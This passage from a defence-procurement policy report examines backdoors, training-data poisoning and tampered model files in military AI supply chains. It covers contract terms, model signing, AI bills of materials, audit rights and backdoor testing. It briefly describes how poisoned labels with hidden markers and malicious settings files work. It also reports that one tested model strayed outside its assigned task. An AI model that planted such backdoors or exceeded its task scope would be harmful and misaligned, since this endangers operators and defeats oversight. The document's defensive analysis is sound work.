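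But open restrictions are much easier to manage than a backdoor. The ministry can read them before it signs a contract and test the model on the tasks it plans to use it for. If the supplier won't allow those uses, the ministry can choose another product. It can do all this without finding that the supplier is a security risk to every defence contract.

The majority's reasoning could also apply to almost any AI company, because every developer trains its own models and most can send updates. If these abilities are enough to make a supplier a risk, the designation doesn't help a buyer tell which suppliers might plant a backdoor.

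The ruling may also discourage the openness that buyers need, because a company that states its restrictions in advance gives the military a reason to exclude it, which it could avoid by hiding them. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former senior national security officials, in a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that the designation could also deter developers from adopting safeguards. They considered it politically motivated because Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the required review.

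### The case for and against exclusion

Excluding a supplier's models protects the ministry from any backdoors in them, including those a scanner would miss. Exclusion is most useful against the attacker who is hardest to detect, a developer who can plant a backdoor during training and then sign the finished file with a genuine key.

A ban on Chinese models does not prevent attacks on suppliers that the buyer trusts. It would not have protected the customers of LiteLLM or of SolarWinds, an American company. Poisoned web pages can also enter the training data of any developer that collects them, whatever its nationality. A ministry that relaxed its other checks after banning Chinese models could become less secure.

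Exclusion can also leave the ministry dependent on fewer companies. Suppose six suppliers each provide a sixth of its models. If a ban leaves two, and they split the work equally, an attacker who compromises one reaches half of the ministry's models instead of a sixth. The ban would still be worthwhile if the excluded companies were much more likely to be compromised, but the ministry should weigh this added risk in its decision.

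The excluded models may also be better or cheaper for some jobs. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security tested how well seven models found vulnerabilities in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five American models. It cost $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability, against at least $9.54 for the American models, though these costs cover only part of a full scan. DeepSeek also strayed outside its assigned task more often than the others, which could be a serious problem on a military network.

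Excluding Anthropic has a similar drawback. The former officials pointed out that the Pentagon remained interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, while excluding the company.

The strictness of a ban should depend on what a hidden behaviour could do. For a drone or a classified intelligence system, a ministry has good reason to exclude models from developers that a hostile state could compel, as well as any models derived from them. The harm could be severe, and no available test can rule out a backdoor. For less sensitive work, Booz Allen suggests that private companies may use untrusted foreign models if they test them independently, control them by contract and monitor them continuously. A ministry could apply the same conditions to a model that summarises public documents on an isolated computer.

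## What do defence buyers now require of AI suppliers?

The US Department of Defense does not yet require suppliers to show that a model's training data and weights are free from tampering. In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to write security requirements that cover both, but set no date for putting them into contracts. Existing terms mostly concern the security of suppliers' own networks or the political neutrality of a language model's answers.

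When Congress orders the secretary of defense to write a policy, the order binds the department, but suppliers usually have no new duty until the department adds one to their contracts. The standard wording for those contracts is in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's addition to the government-wide purchasing rules. Published guidance is voluntary unless a buyer includes it in a contract.

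### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections deal with how the Pentagon must secure and assess AI.

| Section | What the Pentagon must produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | A report to Congress on its current AI security | 31 August 2026 |
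| 1513 | A security framework for AI, and contract terms that make suppliers follow it | None, though a progress update was due on 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | A standard method for assessing AI models | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessments of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025) matters most to suppliers. It covers a system's source code, weights, development data and training methods, as well as the software evaluators use to judge whether it is trustworthy. The framework it requires must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, insider threats, tampering and theft, along with monitoring and incident reporting.

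These duties will apply to companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. For the drone's image recogniser, that could include the company that trains it and a cloud provider that stores its weights. But a labelling firm that works for the developer, or whoever published a base model on a public hub, may have no agreement with the department. The department would have to hold the developer responsible for them.

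The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest level must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. A small image recogniser is unlikely to count as highly capable, but it could still qualify for strong protection because Congress also tied the level of security to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. The department must weigh the benefits of the requirements it sets against how much they would slow AI development.

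The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the framework to enter DFARS once the department has developed it (*CMMC for AI?*, 2026). A limited search found no published framework and no rule that implements it. Such rules can take years. The department did not propose a rule on foreign ownership of contractors, which would carry out parts of the 2020 and 2021 acts, until May 2026 (*Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, Defense Department, 2026). If a rule for Section 1513 took as long, a draft would appear in about 2031. One slow rule is weak grounds for a forecast, but *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House has proposed a team to deal with the DFARS backlog.

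*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (US Congress, 2025) has firmer deadlines, but it binds only the department. The department's policy must address malicious code in saved model files, model tampering and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. It therefore covers model files and, to some extent, model behaviour.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts under Section 1512, but the enacted text puts them in Section 1513. A buyer who relied on the summary might think that a policy on data poisoning was due in June 2026, but Congress set no deadline for that part.

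According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the department still owed Congress its report on AI security three weeks before the August deadline. A limited search found no public copy of the report or the policy. Both may still exist, since the act does not require the department to publish them.

### Assessments from 2027

Of the act's provisions, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (US Congress, 2025) comes closest to requiring tests of model behaviour. It requires an assessment method that includes performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how a developer built the model. The section does not specifically require a search for backdoors.

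Only "major" systems must go through the assessment by January 2028. A major system has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports the department's operations or administration, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing don't count as major. If only 300 specialists flew the drone, its recogniser wouldn't count either, however much damage a backdoor could do.

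Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, criticise this threshold because some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. They also worry about the timetable, since developers release new models many times a year and the first assessments are not due until two years after the act. But a rushed method could produce assessments that reveal little, and the threshold lets a small team start with the systems that affect the most people.

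Section 6601 of the act orders the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. Suppliers would not have to follow it unless a contract required them to.

### Checks on suppliers' networks

Many American defence suppliers must already meet the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how well a contractor protects government information on its own systems. If the drone's training pictures counted as protected information, the developer would have to control access to them. This would make tampering harder, but nobody would check whether the pictures were already poisoned when they arrived or whether the finished model contained a backdoor. The scheme also exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products.

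For now, CMMC relies heavily on suppliers' self-assessments. Its second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required many more suppliers to pass an independent assessment. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that the department suspended that phase but kept the self-assessments. In September, officials were still reading contractors' comments on how to change the scheme, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

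The suspension could delay the AI requirements too. Congress told the department to build the Section 1513 framework on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. The department may be reluctant to add rules for weights and training data to a scheme it is rewriting.

### Contract terms on model behaviour

In October 2026 a Pentagon memo set out detailed contract language on how language models behave, but its purpose was to prevent political bias. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the memo carries out President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Officials can ask for documents about a model's training, evaluation and safeguards, and the terms extend to subcontractors. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may break the rules (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements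 for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

Under the White House budget office's rules, a supplier that resells another company's model may have to disclose its own system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. A buyer could also use these disclosures to look for tampering, because someone could use any of the three to change the model's behaviour after the original developer had finished with it.

These terms apply only to language models, so they would not cover the drone's recogniser. The budget office's rules also exempt national security systems, but encourage agencies to follow them for such systems where practicable. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that coverage of the Pentagon memo does not settle how the memo treats national security systems.

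A clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, deals more directly with the supply chain. It took effect on 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that suppliers must give notice of model changes and security incidents and pass certain duties on to subcontractors. A company that builds its product on someone else's language model remains responsible even though it doesn't control that model.

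The GSA clause covers GSA's own purchases of language-model systems that will receive or produce government data. It might apply to a defence office that buys through a GSA contract, but it is not a general rule for the Pentagon. Buyers who are notified that a model has changed still can't tell from the notice whether the change is safe.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI coding tools

The Pentagon has stricter rules for AI that writes software. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

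Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it as rigorously as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. For proprietary software, the instruction limits department teams to AI services that have formal security approval and meet the requirements in the Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which teams might otherwise treat as advice.

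MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the contract for an AI service must let officials audit and monitor its use, and must guarantee that the supplier will not use government data or prompts to train models outside the department.

Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This record is close to an AI bill of materials, which lists the components and suppliers behind an AI system. If developers used a coding assistant to write the drone's flight software, the record would include the assistant. It might not include the pictures used to train the drone's recogniser, because the requirement covers tools for making software. Listing a dataset doesn't prove that it hasn't been compromised.

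### The allied guidance on AI supply chains

The fullest official advice on AI supply chains comes from an allied group of cyber and intelligence agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, published it on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026.

Seven partners signed the guidance: the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and agencies from Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* has the same text and lists the same partners. It is unclear whether all seven had joined by October.

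The guidance divides an AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It discusses infrastructure and hardware together.

| Component | Main risks | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poor or biased data, poisoning, exposure of private data | Use trusted sources, quarantine and test outside data, verify hashes, remove suspicious or sensitive material |
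| Models | Malicious code in model files, altered weights, backdoors, inputs designed to fool the model | Use file formats that can't run code, keep a register of approved versions, test regularly, monitor inputs and outputs |
| Software | Vulnerable libraries, malicious packages with familiar-looking names | Verify signatures, scan packages, list dependencies, give programs only the permissions they need |
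| Infrastructure and hardware | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI chips, new communication protocols | Require signed drivers and firmware, check software at start-up, separate the management network |
| Third-party services | Breaches at a supplier, systems shared with other customers, unclear responsibilities | Assess suppliers, write security duties and audit rights into contracts, plan for a loss of service |

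For most of these risks, the guidance gives buyers a question to ask suppliers. For data poisoning, the question is "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" A supplier could answer with a general assurance, so the buyer would also need to ask for records. The guidance also recommends that organisations require an AI bill of materials and choose models whose documentation lists training sources and known limitations.

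The advice includes testing outside data on an isolated system before moving it to the buyer's ordinary systems. Each new model version also needs its own verification and approval, so a ministry should not assume that approval of the drone's original recogniser covers the next update.

The agencies also recommend training several models on different datasets and comparing their answers. If one model called a marked tank an ambulance and the others did not, investigators would have reason to examine that model's training data. The agencies acknowledge that this takes extra resources and may not suit low-risk uses.

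The agencies acknowledge that a hash does not reveal tampering that happened before publication. They also warn that security tools for AI are hard to evaluate, so users should check how well a product works before relying on it.

The guidance recommends pruning and fine-tuning to reduce some hidden malware and poisoning, but the retraining experiments described earlier had much more mixed results than this recommendation implies. It also suggests building a model from its components and checking the result against a hash, which works for repeatable steps such as compression but not for training.

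The guidance also states that hostile actors are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names neither the attackers nor the victims. Buyers should treat this claim as a warning from agencies that may have secret evidence, but it adds no case that outsiders can check. The guidance also cites a compromised AI library that mined cryptocurrency in 2024, which matches the well-documented Ultralytics attack.

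The measures are voluntary, and each organisation decides which to adopt based on its own risk assessment. Eight agencies signed the guidance, so it gives buyers a credible basis for contract terms, but a supplier can ignore it if its contract doesn't mention it.

### British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. The policy governs how the ministry's own teams develop, buy and use AI, and binds a supplier only where a contract includes its requirements.

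British defence contracts also use a standard cyber security condition, DEFCON 658. Suppliers must protect the ministry's information to a level that depends on the contract's risk, and must pass this duty to relevant subcontractors. Like CMMC, the condition mainly protects information and the systems that hold it, and it does not set a test for poisoned data or a backdoor in a model's weights.

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. The strategy commits members politically to principles for responsible use, including reliability and traceability, but places no direct duty on companies. Each member sets the terms of its own defence contracts, and NATO's agencies can include security requirements in the contracts they award.

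### Faster adoption and the time left for testing

While the Pentagon develops its security requirements, its leaders are pressing it to adopt AI faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial language models to about three million military, civilian and contract staff. Google's Gemini was the first model available.

Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made a supplier's ability to support this a primary criterion for buying models. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memo's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They think this approach may weaken the balance between speed and security that Congress required in Section 1513.

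On 5 June 2026, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The deadline, 3 October, fell nearly eight months before the Pentagon's standard assessment method is due, so officials had to speed up purchases without a common way to assess them.

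Testing, security approval and installation would all have to fit within the 30-day target, although the target does not require anyone to skip a test. Each new version also needs testing. A team responsible for ten models that each changed four times a year would have 40 assessments, or about one every nine days. The team could gain time if suppliers provided models before public release, or if it accepted assessments from other agencies, which Section 1533 allows.

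Speed has security benefits too. A newer model may resist malicious instructions better than the one it replaces, and a military that can switch suppliers quickly can withdraw a suspect model without losing the service. Both benefits depend on the replacement being trustworthy. The Pentagon could first give a new model to a small group with no access to sensitive systems, then finish testing it before a wider release.

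MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a fiscal year 2027 bill before Congress that includes a plan to speed up the approval and deployment of models on the Pentagon's AI platforms. But it would also create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. That programme could give the Pentagon a central record of suspicious failures, which might help investigators notice similar faults in different units.

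Neither measure was law by autumn 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects the policy bill and defence spending to be settled together. Lawmakers face a government shutdown deadline of 11 December, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*.

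### Pipeline stages without a binding rule

The largest gaps in the US rules described above are at the stages where an attacker could change the model itself. The table compares those rules with the drone's pipeline. General contract terms on quality or fraud may also apply, but they do not require specific checks for AI tampering.

| Pipeline stage | Binding rule on the supplier now | What Congress has ordered |
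|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling training data | No check for poisoning | Section 1513 must cover data poisoning, with no deadline |
| Choosing a base model | Bans on some countries and companies, but no check for tampering | Section 1513 must cover weights, with no deadline |
| Training and fine-tuning | Network security where the supplier holds protected information | Section 1513 must cover insiders and tampering, with no deadline |
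| Compressing and delivering the weights | No check that the delivered model matches the tested one | Section 1513 must cover tampering, with no deadline |
| Making the chip | No check for circuits that work with a backdoor | Section 1513 must cover counterfeit parts, with no deadline |
| Updating the model | Notice of changes to language models under the GSA clause, but no equivalent for the drone | Section 1513 must cover monitoring, with no deadline |
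| Behaviour in service | Neutrality terms for some language models, but no test for hidden behaviour | Section 1533 assessments of major systems by January 2028 |

A buyer can fill these gaps with its own contract terms, though US officials may meet resistance. The 2026 act also required the secretary to set up ways to identify and remove cybersecurity requirements that are duplicates or "unique to single contracts", according to MeriTalk. This should spare suppliers conflicting demands. But until the department has a common standard for weights and training data, a demand for evidence about either may appear in only one contract, making it a candidate for removal.

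## Which contract and audit measures would have caught the published cases?

A buyer that pinned its software versions and checked them by hash would have kept both malicious LiteLLM releases off its machines. Inspecting the whole model file, not just the weights, would have exposed the Mir2k models. Both measures are cheap, and neither requires a supplier to reveal secrets. No current measure would reliably have stopped a backdoor planted through training data. Against that threat, a buyer depends on good records, access to the weights and data, and another model it can switch to.

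### Nine measures and six cases

The table lists the likely effect of each measure for an organisation that used or built the affected system. "Shortened" means someone would probably have noticed the compromise sooner, and "limited" means it would have done less damage. "Perhaps" marks results that depend on facts missing from the published accounts.

| Measure | LiteLLM, 2026 | SolarWinds, 2020 | Mir2k models, 2026 | ByteDance, 2024 | Poisoned web text (demonstration) | Weights altered in memory (demonstration) |
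|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions checked by hash | Prevented | Nothing | Limited | Perhaps shortened | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model signing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI bill of materials | Limited | Limited | Limited | Nothing | Limited | Nothing |
| Training-data records | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Limited | Nothing |
| Independent testing with access to the weights | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented | Nothing | Perhaps prevented | Nothing |
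| Retesting after each update | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps shortened | Limited | Nothing | Perhaps prevented | Nothing |
| Integrity checks on running systems | Shortened | Perhaps shortened | Shortened | Perhaps shortened | Nothing | Shortened |
| Incident notice with credential replacement | Prevented | Limited | Limited | Nothing | Limited | Perhaps limited |
| Earlier version or second supplier | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Perhaps limited | Limited |

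These assessments are judgements rather than test results, which are scarce. *Agents of Chaos* lists 660 pairings of an attack on AI agents with a safeguard against it. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of them, or 42%.

Specifying an exact version works only if the buyer also checks the hash, because attackers can move a version label to a malicious release, as they did with Trivy. Refusing any release less than a week old would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI quarantined each bad version within three hours. It would not have avoided the backdoors in XZ Utils or SolarWinds, which lasted five weeks and nine months respectively. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so the buyer needs a rule for exceptions.

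A hash doesn't cover anything that a program downloads after it starts. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter fetched its instructions from a public web page. The Hacker News points out that this let the attackers change the malware without touching the model's repository. The hash of every file there would have stayed the same.

Pinning the Mir2k models to a fixed version would have blocked the update that added the malicious instruction. According to HeadTopics, the earlier file already contained the dormant program, though 黃 describes the first uploads as clean.

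Both LiteLLM attacks depended on credentials that someone should have revoked. A contract should therefore require more than a promise to replace credentials. The supplier should have to show that the old ones no longer work, which it can do by trying to log in with them.

Retesting might have caught the bad LiteLLM releases if the buyer had first run them on an isolated machine that recorded every attempted connection. The same test would have had to run much longer to catch the SolarWinds backdoor, which waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators.

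At ByteDance, the intern allegedly altered code to disrupt colleagues' work. A training system that ran only code with an approved hash might have stopped this, unless the intern also had permission to approve code.

### What a model signature covers

A model may consist of dozens of files, and an attacker needs to change only one. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing all of them together. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, one signature can cover the weights, the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and even datasets. The process has four steps:

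1. The publisher's program computes a hash of each file and lists the file names with their hashes.
2. It signs the list with a private key that only the publisher should hold, and stores the list and signature in a separate file.
3. The buyer's program checks the signature, which reveals whether anyone has altered the list.
4. It then hashes the files that the buyer received and compares the results with the list.

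The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a program that carries out these steps, describes the last two steps. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains how the signature file is built. The innermost layer, called the statement, holds the file names and hashes. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle holds the material needed to verify the signature.

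The format can also hold other information about the model, but in 2025 software did not yet support this. OpenSSF planned to use it for training-data sources, the hardware used and compliance records. A signature would show who had supplied this information but would not show that it was true.

The OpenSSF format allows self-signed certificates, which anyone can create, so the contract should name the expected signer exactly. This would have helped catch the fake Privacy Filter, whose publisher was "Open-OSS" instead of "openai".

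Checking only the publisher's name gives weaker protection. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe a scenario in which a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account and an attacker registers the same name. Any system that still fetches the model by name would then receive the attacker's version. A buyer that required the original publisher's signature would reject it.

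Many open-weight models have no signature. A ministry can inspect a copy of such a model, sign it with its own key and let its machines run only that copy. This protects the file from later changes, but if the inspection misses a backdoor, the ministry will sign a compromised model.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list of parts that some software suppliers already provide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as arguing in 2023 that such lists should include AI models and their data. In July 2026, CISA and its partners updated the minimum elements for the general software list in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

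In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the 50 additional fields for AI, which fall into seven groups. Suppliers can record them in SPDX or CycloneDX, the two main machine-readable formats. The fields below are the most useful for investigating tampering.

| Field | What the supplier enters | How it helps a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Model producer | Every company that trained or fine-tuned the model | Reveals a developer the buyer has excluded |
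| Model description | The models from which this one derives, and known weaknesses | Identifies products that share a suspect base model |
| Model hash value | A hash of the weights or other model files | Shows whether the delivered file is the listed one |
| Dataset provenance | Where the data came from, and who collected, cleaned and labelled it | Leads investigators to the source of a bad example |
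| Dataset hash | A hash of the dataset file | Shows whether the data has changed since the supplier listed it |
| Infrastructure software | Libraries, firmware and other software needed to run the system | Shows within minutes whether the system uses a package such as LiteLLM |
| Generation context | Whether the list describes the software before, during or after the build | Shows whether the list describes the product the buyer received |
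| Security metrics | Results of security tests, such as resistance to manipulation | Gives the buyer a claim to check |

A supplier can fill in many of these fields with very little information. Under the guidelines, whoever compiles the list enters a model file's hash as "unknown" if they have no access to the file. For training methods, a link to a published description is enough. A defence contract should state which fields must not be left blank, marked "unknown" or filled in with only a link.

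None of the 50 fields shows whether a model contains a backdoor. The security metrics could include the result of a backdoor scan, but the guidelines do not require one. A supplier that had unknowingly fine-tuned a backdoored base model could complete every field truthfully. The working group warns that a bill of materials is not sufficient and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

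The G7 fields are voluntary, and ANSSI, France's cyber agency, expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A contract should therefore name the version it requires. Companies interested in Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme, will need to document components throughout their supply chains anyway, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

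### Audit rights to buy before signing

A ministry can't inspect weights or training data unless its contract gives it access. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. Under this guidance, programmes that will retrain a model or move it to other equipment should plan how "rights to training data, model weights, and supporting documentation will be secured" (quoted in Trope's legal analysis, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*).

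The quoted passages are about maintaining and adapting models, but an auditor needs the same material to find tampering. Running a scanner requires the weights, and searching for a hidden marker requires the training pictures and their labels.

Negotiating these rights later is expensive. Trope cites a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office on weapons the military had bought without the technical data needed to maintain them. The Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft at government depots, but some subcontractors declined to provide the data. The auditors concluded that the Pentagon has the most bargaining power early in a purchase.

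The contract should require the supplier to keep training records from the first day, because they may not exist later. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that nobody can reconstruct a training run exactly, so the records made at the time are the only authoritative account of it. The contract should also require the supplier to impose the same duties on its labelling firm and other subcontractors.

The Pentagon buys some technology through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside its standard purchasing rules. Trope notes that these agreements don't have to include the usual clauses, so the buyer gets only the rights it negotiates.

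If the ministry rents access to a model on the supplier's servers, it may never receive the weights and would need a right to inspect them remotely or at the supplier's premises. A hosted model can change considerably while keeping its name, so the ministry should also ask the supplier to record the hash of the model in use, give notice before replacing it, and keep the old version available for an agreed period. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months.

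Suppliers will object that weights and training data are trade secrets. Trope describes AI models as "crown jewels" that many companies keep where no customer can examine them. The concern is reasonable, but a cleared laboratory could examine the model on the supplier's own computers and report only the findings. The objection is also weaker for a fine-tuned open-weight model, because anyone can already download most of what the supplier is selling.

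Trope warns that many AI developers may decline to bid if the Pentagon insists on deciding when, how and by whom a model is retrained. They fear that the military could retrain a reconnaissance model to select targets, a use the developers may have prohibited. A right to inspect the model does not raise this problem, so a ministry that mainly wants protection from tampering could buy inspection rights for every model and retraining rights only where it needs them.

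### One purchase, from tender to field update

Suppose a ministry wants software that finds and labels vehicles in reconnaissance pictures for its analysts. The winning bidder, a firm with 20 employees, will fine-tune an open-weight image model on 40,000 labelled pictures. The firm and all figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Evidence the ministry asks for | Finding that stops acceptance |
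|---|---|---|
| Tender | The base model, every model it derives from, all subcontractors, and agreement to the audit rights | An undisclosed or excluded developer, or a refusal to allow inspection |
| Base model | Its hash, its source, the publisher's signature if one exists, and a scan of every file | Unexplained data after the weights, hidden instructions, or code that must run when the model loads |
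| Training data | The source and labeller of each picture, and a hash of the full set | Pictures with no known source, or wrong labels that share a marker |
| Fine-tuning | Training code, software hashes, logs and a list of everyone with access | A gap in the logs, or weights that the recorded training run did not produce |
| Delivery | Signed final weights, a complete bill of materials, and test results from the ministry's own hardware | A hash that does not match, or a trigger that investigators can reproduce |
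| Field use | A record of the versions behind each answer, and regular tests on a fixed set of pictures | Changed answers without an approved update, or an unexpected network connection |
| Update | A list of changes, a new signature and bill of materials, and new test results | A change missing from the list, or failure on pictures that the old version labelled correctly |

In field use, a stopping finding means that the ministry withdraws the model and returns to the last approved version or to human analysts.

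#### Before training

The ministry should require a base model that loads without running its publisher's code. Some models on public hubs need such code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice on five model-sharing platforms and call it a critical security concern. If the firm can't avoid the code, someone should review it line by line and pin the reviewed version.

Even when a model's weights are in a safe format, its other files still need checking. According to 黃, the security firm Spectrum Security warned that models in the Safetensors format still rely on separate settings files, where an attacker could put malicious instructions. The ministry could check GGUF files with malspark's gguf-radar.

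To check the training data, the ministry could have a second person label every picture without seeing the first label. At ten seconds a picture, this would take about 111 hours, or three working weeks. Suppose ordinary mistakes cause the two labellers to disagree on 800 pictures, and an attacker has added a marker to another 200 and labelled them wrongly. A reviewer would then have 1,000 disagreements to examine, and a fifth of them would contain the same marker. This check would miss an attack that leaves the labels correct.

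#### Training and delivery

The ministry could avoid relying on the firm's training system by running the fine-tuning itself. The firm would supply its code and settings, and the ministry would run them on an isolated computer with the data it had checked. The resulting weights would differ slightly from the firm's, as they do between any two training runs, but both models should perform similarly on the same test pictures. The ministry would then use its own model, so an intruder in the firm's network could no longer swap the finished model, though a backdoor in the base model might survive.

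The delivered weights should go to a laboratory that the firm did not choose. Scanners often raise false alarms, so an alarm should only pause acceptance while investigators try to reproduce the suspected trigger.

A clean result can create false confidence. To measure how reliably the laboratory finds backdoors, the ministry could give it ten copies of a similar model after planting backdoors in five. If the laboratory finds only two of the five, officials will know not to rely heavily on its approval. The laboratory's report should also name the kinds of attack it could not test for, such as circuits in a chip that work together with the model.

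#### The cost to a small firm

An audit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the contract. If it costs £60,000, it adds 20% to a £300,000 purchase but only 0.2% to one worth £30 million. The ministry could pay for the audit separately, so small firms would not have to include its cost in their bids. It could also reuse its inspection of the base model whenever another supplier offers a product built on exactly the same file.

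Auditors can save money by not repeating checks that the firm has already passed. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) finds that established security standards deal with many risks to AI data, such as theft and unauthorised access, but do not cover poisoned training data or backdoors in neural networks well. If the firm holds a recognised security certificate, the ministry should spend most of the audit budget on those two risks.

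#### Field updates

Six months later, the firm offers an update that recognises a new type of vehicle. The ministry should approve all the parts together: the base model, the fine-tuned add-ons, the settings and the compressed file. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that a small add-on trained for one base model behaves unpredictably on another, and that ordinary software tools don't check for this. They propose a single file that locks the version of every part. The ministry could also use this file to restore the previous system.

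The record of versions behind each answer helps investigators tell which change caused a fault, for example when the model, its settings and a filter all changed within two weeks.

Full retesting could take weeks, which is a serious problem if the new vehicle is already on the battlefield. The contract could allow a fast route in which the ministry checks the signature, the list of changes and the fixed set of pictures within a day. A few analysts would then use the update alongside the old version while the full tests continue. The ministry should agree these rules before an emergency, since LiteLLM's hurried change to its release rules helped the October attacker.

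### The IAPS, INSS and TrojAI proposals

A single ministry can't solve all these problems through its contracts, and three of the main reports on the subject propose wider measures. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for IAPS, concentrate on the companies that train the most capable models. They make four recommendations to the US government:

- Intelligence agencies should test the security of these companies' systems, while private security firms try to poison their models.
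- NIST should write voluntary security frameworks for protecting AI throughout its development.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre where developers and national security agencies share information about threats.
- Government research agencies should start programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models in use.

An exercise of the first kind might have shown ByteDance that an intern could disrupt other people's training runs. Its result would apply only to the systems and attacks tested, so it would need repeating. A voluntary framework could have changed the published cases only if companies had adopted it, but it would give ministries common wording for their contracts. It would also let small suppliers prepare one set of evidence for several customers.

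The information-sharing centre would be most useful in a fast-moving attack. Five days passed between the malicious Trivy release and the first attack on LiteLLM, and a warning during that time could have prompted LiteLLM to replace its passwords. But the proposed centre is for developers of the most advanced models, so LiteLLM might not have received the warning. Including software suppliers and small defence contractors would make the centre more useful but would also make secret information harder to protect.

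The research programmes address the largest gap in the table, the lack of a reliable defence against poisoned training data, but they would take years to help a buyer.

Banerjee and Aarne leave out less advanced models to avoid unnecessary costs. That is sensible for most commercial products but a poor fit for defence. The imagery model in the example is small, but a backdoor in it could hide an enemy's vehicles.

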